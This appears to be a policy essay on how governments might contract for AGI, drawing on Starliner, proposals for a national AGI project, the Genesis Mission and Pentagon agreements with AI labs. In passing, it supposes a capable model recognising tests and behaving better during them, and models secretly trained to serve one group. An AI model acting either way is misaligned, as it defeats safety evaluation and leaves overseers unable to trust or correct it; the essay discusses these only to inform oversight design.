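In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate Starliner's crewed flight, and the agency published the team's report a year later. The investigators blamed technical faults, gaps in testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in working culture, according to Smithsonian Magazine. California Insider reported that NASA's supervision had also been inadequate and that its staff had been too far from the work to understand Starliner's problems. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, emphasised of the spacecraft that "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space", in a statement quoted by NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

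One of the faults should have been visible before launch. The system that slows Starliner to leave orbit lacked a required backup, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*. The fixed price gave Boeing a reason to spend less on testing, which made NASA's checks more important. But the fixed-price contract alone cannot explain the failure, because SpaceX succeeded under one too.

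NASA's wish for competition also affected its judgement of safety. In February 2026 Isaacman declared Boeing's flight a Type A mishap, the most serious category. He said NASA should have done so from the start, but internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule had prevented it (ClickOrlando, 2026). NASA officials were so anxious to keep a second supplier that they were slow to admit how badly its flight had gone, even though having two suppliers is supposed to let a buyer reject bad work.

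Boeing said it had already made substantial progress on the technical problems and its culture, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reported that the capsule was ready in late October 2026 for an uncrewed cargo flight in January 2027. That flight will not test all the changes. NASA hopes to fly astronauts on the capsule again in mid-2028, about two years before it plans to retire the station.

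### Dependence on SpaceX

In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, but withdrew the threat within hours. If SpaceX had carried it out, the company would have lost a great deal of revenue and probably faced legal action. But Starliner was out of service, so NASA had no other American spacecraft that could carry its astronauts to the International Space Station and would have had to ask Russia for seats.

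When DuPont left Hanford, the government had General Electric take over running the plant. NASA could not have handed Dragon to another company, because it had chosen to buy flights and let SpaceX own the spacecraft. That choice probably saved money and encouraged SpaceX to invest, but it also meant that NASA's only protection against losing one supplier was having another that worked.

SpaceX could cause the same problem even without a dispute, because it plans to phase out Dragon and Falcon 9 in favour of Starship, a larger vehicle. CBS News reported that NASA wants Starliner partly for flights to private space stations in the 2030s.

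### Which conditions an AGI contract could meet

The cargo agreements worked largely because anyone could tell whether a capsule had reached the station. NASA also had engineers who could set sensible milestones and spot mistakes. Its cargo office employed at most 14 civil servants, but they could call on specialists across the agency, and station staff checked hundreds of safety and docking requirements. NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, gave much of the credit to the quality of the people NASA had assigned, and warned that the method would not suit every programme. NASA could also drop Rocketplane Kistler because other companies wanted the work and the station did not yet depend on it.

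An AGI contract could meet some of these conditions. Several frontier labs could compete, and they can raise far more private money than Rocketplane Kistler could. Officials could pay for a working data centre, delivered model weights, or a model's results on problems the lab had never seen. They would have more trouble finding experts, given the shortages GAO found at the agencies it studied.

A contract that pays for safety would be much harder to write. Suppose it pays a lab $500 million if its model completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous action. A model that takes a dangerous action once in every 10,000 tasks, on average, would still pass about 37% of the time. If it carried out ten million tasks a day in use, it would take about 1,000 dangerous actions daily. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. But the payment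 would give the lab a reason to train the model for those particular tests, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

The government could instead pay the lab for giving independent evaluators full access and reporting every result, good or bad. Revealing a fault would then not reduce its payment. But the lab would earn the money whatever the results showed, as Boeing did for its analysis of Future Combat Systems, so officials would also need the power to halt the work or block the model's release. The cargo agreements gave NASA no such power over a company's other business, and a lab paying half the cost would probably resist it. Starliner also suggests that officials who need the supplier to succeed should not make this decision.

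## Proposals for a national AGI project and the Genesis Mission

By November 2026 the US government had no programme to build AGI, although people had been proposing one for more than two years. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a state-run project in June 2024. A commission that advises Congress recommended one in November 2024, and Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, published a plan in April 2025. All three would rely on people who already work at private labs. They differ over who would pay and how closely the government would supervise the work.

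The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. But Genesis applies AI to scientific research, and companies take part voluntarily.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will realise that AI much smarter than people would be a decisive military technology, and will start some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the timing to the Covid pandemic, when the US government did little in February 2020 and then appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. He calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning he expects the project to happen whether or not it is a good idea.

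Aschenbrenner thinks the government could seize the labs but probably won't. It would more likely use defence contracts or something similar to set up a joint venture with the labs and the large cloud companies. The labs would then "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would supply trillions of dollars. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because Congress knew so little about the original Manhattan Project. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products privately, as Boeing did when it built airliners after its bombers.

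Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably cannot stop China's intelligence services from stealing its models unless American agencies help. He also thinks that competing labs would find it hard to slow down if safety tests gave worrying results. He does not want chief executives to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and trusts the courts, laws and customs that already restrain the government's use of force. The security argument is the easiest to accept, but it is at least as good a reason to help the labs protect themselves as to merge them.

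Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with AI labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The troubled histories of Future Combat Systems and the F-35 make that comparison not very reassuring. He acknowledges he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and says hardly anyone has worked out how to organise one.

Critics also dispute that the project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that modern armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these and often aren't the largest customer. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay is not a neutral forecast, because describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. That may be true, but a prediction can help bring about an event and still be correct. His forecast runs to 2028, so it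 is too early to say he was wrong.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study the relationship between the two countries. Its 12 members voted unanimously for the *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

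The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These standards differ, because a model could match most people in every field without beating the best mathematician at mathematics. An official who wanted to pay a lab for reaching AGI, as NASA paid for cargo deliveries, would first have to choose between them.

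The recommendation asks Congress for two actions. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know that its customer will still have money in three years, which annual appropriations cannot guarantee. The second is to have the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for ranking its orders, so that suppliers have to fill those orders before any others.

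The Commission did not say who would own the resulting models, which agency would run the programme or who would inspect it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

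Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, criticised the Commission in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though one chapter covered competition with China over AI. He suspected that some commissioners had inserted the recommendation because they wanted to test the public's reaction.

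Ball also doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. He thought AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which armies use for almost everything, and nobody would have organised the development of electricity as a Manhattan Project. He asked three questions that the Commission had not answered: who would choose between the labs' different technical approaches, whether foreign researchers could stay, and whether the military would release AGI to the public.

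One of his arguments now looks weaker. In late 2024 he suspected that the next generation of large models would disappoint, which would have made enormous data centres unnecessary, but models have improved quickly since then and companies have kept building. Because investors have paid for the data centres without a national programme, however, his question about what the government would add has more force.

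### How far priority orders could go

Ball explained that a DX rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips, existing data-centre capacity, electrical transformers and the labs' own models, though it does not let the government seize private property. He thought this priority came close to giving the government command over any resource it considered necessary.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might take this further by using the Defense Production Act. The president could compel companies to accept national defence contracts and could control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government took nearly all the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, so the labs would have to join the project or stop competing. Shareholders would keep their companies, but the result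 could be much the same as nationalisation.

This is the most coercive form of soft nationalisation by contract, and it is legally uncertain. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Companies would probably challenge such a finding in court. Priority orders also suit chips better than research, because a company's reluctance doesn't change the chips it delivers but could make its research worse.

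### Gladstone AI's security plan

Gladstone's founders wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and people who build data centres. The report is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

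Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, faster American research also helps China, and the United States has no real lead until it secures the labs. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the public version of their report has many redactions, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the evidence is.

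They recommend new data centres far from cities, with security designed in from the start. They also want the project to include offensive operations that delay Chinese AI development. They acknowledge this could provoke retaliation, but expect China to sabotage a private lab close to superintelligence anyway.

Government officials told Harris and Harris that the Department of Energy would probably be the best agency to oversee the project. The department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run frontier research from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command. The labs would do the research in a public-private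 partnership.

Money is another reason for this division. In 2025 the large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure, mostly for AI, and Harris and Harris think a secure project would cost significantly more than that each year. Even $300 billion is well over twice the roughly $122 billion that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost. They propose that private investors fund improvements in the AI's abilities in return for profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund.

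This saves public money, but it creates a conflict when something goes wrong. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to stop if its security fails or if the AI looks too hard to control. Investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press it to continue, and officials might worry that the investors would refuse to pay for the next stage.

Harris and Harris give more thought to inspection than Aschenbrenner or the Commission do. They want the oversight team to talk directly to researchers, because lab insiders told them that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. They would protect whistleblowers and require staff to report problems. They would also have several people approve major decisions, as in the control of nuclear weapons, and bar anyone from questioning a highly persuasive AI alone.

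These measures would mostly help insiders check one another. Harris and Harris promise democratic accountability and as much transparency as possible, but they also treat freedom-of-information requests and local planning records as security leaks. Both concerns are reasonable, but the plan does not specify which facts the public would still learn.

| | Aschenbrenner | The Commission | Harris and Harris |
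|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | A joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the state | Not stated | A public-private partnership, probably under the Energy Department |
| Who pays | Congress, with trillions of dollars | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Investors pay for research, the government for security and oversight |
| Who decides | A government chain of command | The executive branch | The labs day to day, with officials able to halt the work |
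| Who inspects | Congress and existing institutions | Not stated | An oversight team with direct access to researchers |

### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of carrying out the mission, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates other agencies.

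The Energy Department's main task is to build a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. This gives researchers access to the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and agents, and eventually robotic laboratories. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems for researchers to work on, ten of them nuclear. According to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*, the targets include halving the time it takes to deploy nuclear plants and making decisions on connecting projects to the electricity grid up to 100 times faster. The list had grown to 33 problems by the mission's first anniversary.

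In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir all signed, according to MyChesCo's *DOE’s Genesis Mission Taps AI Giants in Bid to Supercharge U.S. Science*. The agreements were non-binding memorandums of understanding, POWER reported, so they did not oblige any lab to train a particular model or accept government inspectors.

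The department also set up a consortium in February 2026 to match companies and universities with the national laboratories. TechWerx, a separate organisation, administers the consortium, whose members run working groups on subjects such as testing models and sharing data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. The executive order directed the department to write standard agreements and clear rules on who owns the intellectual property from this work. If the department does that well, it could avoid the kind of dispute the Pentagon has had over F-35 repair data.

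### The first year's money and results

The department first showed the platform publicly in July 2026, in a pre-recorded video. Users can choose from several companies' models and start work without buying access themselves, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Some of the audience were impressed, while others were disappointed that the demonstration was not live. The department also announced awards to 278 research teams and had allocated $250 million of the $293 million set aside for them. Most of the awards went to small first-phase projects, and the largest, $60 million, went to a three-year nuclear energy project.

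Companies have contributed more than the department has given out. The Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in commitments from partners that July, and by November the total from industry was $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies presumably value these contributions at roughly their usual prices, so the cost to them may be much lower.

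About 15 federal agencies had together committed more than $5 billion, but new money from Congress was harder to get. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed a final budget by late November. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said funding was limiting its progress.

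So far the mission has mostly produced a working platform, funded teams and a large group of partners. Its long-term goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. After one year there is little evidence of whether it will meet that goal, and officials would first have to agree on how to measure progress.

### Why Genesis is not an AGI programme

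The executive order never mentions AGI. It calls for models designed for particular scientific fields and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. Gil told FedScoop that people often miss that Genesis is "AI for something", meaning science and engineering (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

The labs would also carry on building frontier models if Genesis ended. They supply models to the mission, while the government supplies data, supercomputers and scientific problems. No lab depends on the mission for much of its income. The Senate's $468 million is less than 0.5% of the annual cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

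Genesis could still make a later AGI programme easier to start. It is giving the Energy Department secure computing, experience with the labs' models, and agreements with the companies that such a programme would need. The ten laboratories under the department's Office of Science have about 28,000 staff, according to Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of those staff might be able to check a frontier lab's work, as the Chicago physicists checked DuPont's.

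The department has a mixed record as a supervisor, but the under secretary for science runs Genesis, and GAO took the science office off its high-risk list years ago. An AGI programme would probably do better under that part of the department than under the cleanup office, although the labs' work would be much harder to supervise than a typical research laboratory's.

### The case for a single project

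The best argument for merging the labs is that a merger could allow more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of China. If it stops for two months to investigate a dangerous fault, the American rival overtakes it. A merged project could stop for two months and still be four months ahead of China.

The merged project would keep some of this advantage even if China responded by speeding up. If China halved the lead to three months, the project could still pause for two months. But a law that made every American lab pause together would also preserve the lead, without a merger. The argument for a single project is therefore strongest if regulators could not enforce a joint pause.

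Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines these trade-offs in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Pooling the labs' computers could increase the American lead, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. It might also be politically harder to stop, because the government would have justified it as a way to beat China.

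Competition can improve safety too. Rival labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell systems that customers trust. A single project would lose these incentives, though it isn't clear how strong they are compared with the pressure to release models quickly.

The security argument is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Harris and Harris warn that an enemy could disable the main data centre and force the project to move to a less secure one. Several projects would be less vulnerable to a single attack, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not help protect all of them.

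A national project could also provoke the attack it was meant to withstand. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence rather than accept permanent inferiority. Harris and Harris reply that sabotage is just as likely if a private company gets close. That may be true of the final stage, but an official programme with a public goal of winning the race would probably alarm Beijing earlier. Harris and Harris also say that a project of this size would use too much electricity to hide.

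Forethought does not think cost alone will force the labs to merge. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. For example, if each project spent $100 billion on training and they shared $250 billion in revenue equally, each would make a profit of $25 billion. Antitrust law would also make a private merger difficult.

### Power in the executive branch

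Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. It stresses that it is very uncertain about this.

At present, a lab that hid a dangerous ability in its model might be caught by experts at rival labs. After a merger, most of those experts would work for the same project. Forethought is particularly concerned about "secret loyalties", where someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. Fewer independent experts would be able to detect this. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society might fall far behind those who controlled them.

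Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would be more dangerous than government control, because a chief executive faces far weaker restraints than a president. He says the government already has enough weapons to seize power, but that its institutions have prevented this for centuries.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look, because both include an independent check on whoever controls the AI. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress and the courts, but Congress can restrain a programme only if it knows what the programme is doing, and courts need people to carry out their orders. The wartime project kept most members of Congress uninformed, and AI that could replace soldiers and officials would leave fewer people able to refuse an illegal order. Harris and Harris worry about this too, and suggest that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up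 more powerful than any leader in history.

Forethought proposes ways to make a single project less dangerous. The government could limit it to the initial training of models and safety testing, and require it to share slightly weaker models with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The government could also bar the project from political lobbying and buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with overwhelming power might ignore them. If there were several projects instead, each company would have its own commercial reasons to keep selling advanced models.

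### An allied project

Another way to divide control is to bring in other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first organisation to build AGI becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. It argues that, if this could happen, a coalition of democratic countries should run the project, with fixed voting shares. It recommends making the arrangement temporary, so that the members can negotiate a permanent one later. It also recommends giving countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty.

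Forethought discusses Intelsat as one model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, under interim agreements that they replaced with permanent ones in 1973. A private company, Comsat, represented the United States and at first held a majority of the shares. The arrangement gave other countries a reason to join without giving them control at the start.

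An allied AGI project would make it harder for a single president to misuse the technology if the allies had real access to it. If all the computers and model weights were in the United States, an American government could break the agreement and keep them. Allies would have more protection if they held some of the chips or weights themselves, but that would give thieves more places to attack. Intelsat's members had less to lose from a dispute than members of an AGI project would, because a communications satellite could not give its owner control over the other members.

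### Nationalisation and public ownership

Talk of outright nationalisation became more common in 2026. Elon Musk and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, joined Sam Altman in publicly raising the possibility. Their remarks are not evidence that the government was planning a takeover.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, arguing from the left, have long called for public bodies to build AI and offer it as a public service, so that a few companies do not decide how everyone uses it. In 2026 they proposed that the government nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase much cheaper and let the public benefit from technology that investors no longer wanted to fund.

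Public ownership determines who receives the profits, but not who controls the models. A president could direct a state-owned lab as easily as a military one unless Congress gave the lab an independent board, protected its funding and required it to publish its decisions. Supporters of public ownership and of a security-led project might therefore need many of the same safeguards, even though they want AGI for different purposes.

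### What a lab would lose if its staff left

A government that seized a lab would get its computers, code and model weights, but could not be sure of keeping its researchers. Much of what they know is not written down, such as which experiments failed, which warning signs matter during a long training run, and why a colleague chose one method over another. A new team could run the existing model on the first day, but could take months or years to produce a better one.

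A change of ownership alone might not make researchers leave, just as most workers at a nuclear site stay when the contractor changes. Working conditions would be a greater problem. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave. Researchers at successful labs can often find another well-paid job or afford not to work, and some would object to building military AI.

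Security rules could also exclude people who wanted to stay. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, which they regard as an espionage risk. Removing them all might make a project safer from spies but much worse at research. Harris and Harris suggest replacing the slow official clearance process with fast private background checks, though the project would still have to decide which foreign researchers to trust.

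This objection is weaker against a contract that leaves the lab intact, with its own managers and pay. It may also weaken over time. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI had written as much as half of their company's code. Writing code is only part of research, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to do most of the work before superintelligence arrives. If that happens, the state would need far fewer willing employees, and staff would lose much of their power to stop a project they considered dangerous, whether a company or the government was running it.

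## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier labs, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototype AI tools for the military, each worth up to $200 million over two years. In 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the agreements so that it could run the labs' models on classified networks and use them for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to roughly those terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it.

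### How much money the Pentagon committed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made OpenAI's award in June 2025 and the other three in July. It wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction (CDAO, 2025). It also hoped the labs would learn what the military needed.

All four awards were other transaction agreements for a fixed amount. The department, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, committed $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, apparently acting for xAI (Department of War, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's award started with the same amount. The four labs began with about $8 million between them, or 1% of their combined ceilings of $800 million.

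By the end of March 2026, the government had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and committed one more dollar to it, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public record of the award. The government may have added money to the other three agreements later, so these figures are a minimum.

### What the labs agreed to do

The announcements gave few details of the work. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit brought out more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that went well beyond selling software.

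The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics. They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on their models' performance and how they expected the technology to develop. In return, the labs could receive military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. Google was to report on how adversaries used AI and run seminars on responsible AI use. Engineers and policy staff from all four labs were to join tabletop exercises, in which people work through a simulated crisis.

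The labs would also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that asking companies to report the dangers of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs have given little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that make the companies look important.

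The Pentagon still has good reason to ask the labs for forecasts, since nobody outside a lab knows much about its unreleased models. It could also ask each of the four labs about the others' forecasts, though this works poorly if all four benefit from making AI sound powerful.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, allows company engineers to work within combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations in each region. This helps the lab see how soldiers use its model, but it also makes the commands more dependent on the lab's staff.

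The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which officials blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. This absence proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### The disputed passage on refusals

One of the released documents, modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, commits the company to testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A model refuses when it declines a user's request, usually for safety reasons. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

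OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman said the document appeared to be an early draft and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence casts doubt on these accounts. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

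The signed page does not prove that OpenAI accepted the wording, because the company may have signed a version of P00003 with different text. But the Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks before the February amendment replaced it. The government could settle this by releasing the document OpenAI signed on 6 February. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon seems to have asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

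Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean only that the model will discuss weapons and attacks, which an intelligence analyst needs and a consumer chatbot may refuse to do. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true, because a model could refuse 1% of requests after it stopped blocking legitimate work or after it started helping with unlawful work.

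### How the buying route decides whose terms apply

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, argued that a supplier should not restrict how the military uses its product. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, replied that contractors routinely set such restrictions. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, she explains that their right to do so depends on how the government buys the product, the type of contract, and the negotiated terms.

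| How the agency buys | Where the terms come from | How far the agency can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | It can ask for wider rights, often at extra cost |
| AI added to an existing software licence | The existing licence | It would have to reopen the whole deal |
| Order through a government-wide schedule | Terms the General Services Administration negotiated | Very little |
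| Negotiated contract under the standard rules | Talks between the agency and the vendor | A great deal, but the process is slow |
| Other transaction agreement | Talks between the two sides, with few required clauses | As much as the vendor will accept |

In a commercial purchase, the lab's restrictions apply unless the agency negotiates them away. An other transaction agreement has no such default, so any restrictions depend on what the two sides negotiate. When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, it said the Pentagon would have to follow the company's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

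The procurement route also matters when a lab sells through another contractor, as when Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven system. The lab's limits on use may then be in its commercial agreement with the contractor, to which the government may not be a party.

### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth tried to set one rule for all these routes. In a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work.

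Tillipman thinks the second order could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If so, a lab that dropped its written restrictions but trained its model to refuse the same requests would not satisfy the Pentagon.

The clause has the most effect where the law is permissive or unclear. Suppose the military buys phone location records from a data broker and wants to use a model to identify people who attended a protest. If government lawyers consider this legal, the clause lets the military go ahead, even if the lab's policy forbids it. A court might later disagree with the lawyers, but the military would already have used the model.

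### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, after a few days of negotiation. Sam Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's wording, but the company has not released the full text, so its claims are hard to check.

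OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it also rules out three uses: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. But the published clause on weapons bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. Tillipman finds only limited support for this in the published excerpt, which cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but does not make clear whether a newer version would replace it.

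In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year. If the contract follows whichever version of the directive is in force, the Pentagon can change the limit on its own use of the model by revising the directive.

The wording on surveillance changed within days of signing. Users boycotted OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. Defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

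This is an improvement, and it would probably rule out the location-data example. But Tillipman objects to the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign group's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of 500 Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it had not broken the agreement because the analyst was looking for foreigners. A definition of surveillance that covered foreseeable side effects would close most of this gap.

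### Control of the safety filters

OpenAI relies less on the contract's wording than on what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other controls it runs around the model. It supplies the model only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the filters, and has security-cleared employees involved in the work. A filter can stop a forbidden request immediately, while a contract usually gives the lab a remedy only after a violation.

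OpenAI also argues that cloud delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but less clear for a system that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to the weapon. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to detect this use.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the filters. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over a private company's power to limit the military, yet appears to have left OpenAI with considerable power of that kind. Altman seems to regard this power as fragile. He told staff that good models might make the government willing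 to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and that he expected a rival, probably xAI, to offer whatever the government wanted.

Trump's June memorandum complicates OpenAI's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system. Companies also may not materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's new filters could fall under either rule if they blocked requests the model used to answer. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

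Google reportedly gave up more control. According to TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The agreement reportedly says the system "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, though the comparison is tentative because Reuters could not confirm the report.

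### More suppliers for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use AI on classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. It later added Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks that carry some of the military's most sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

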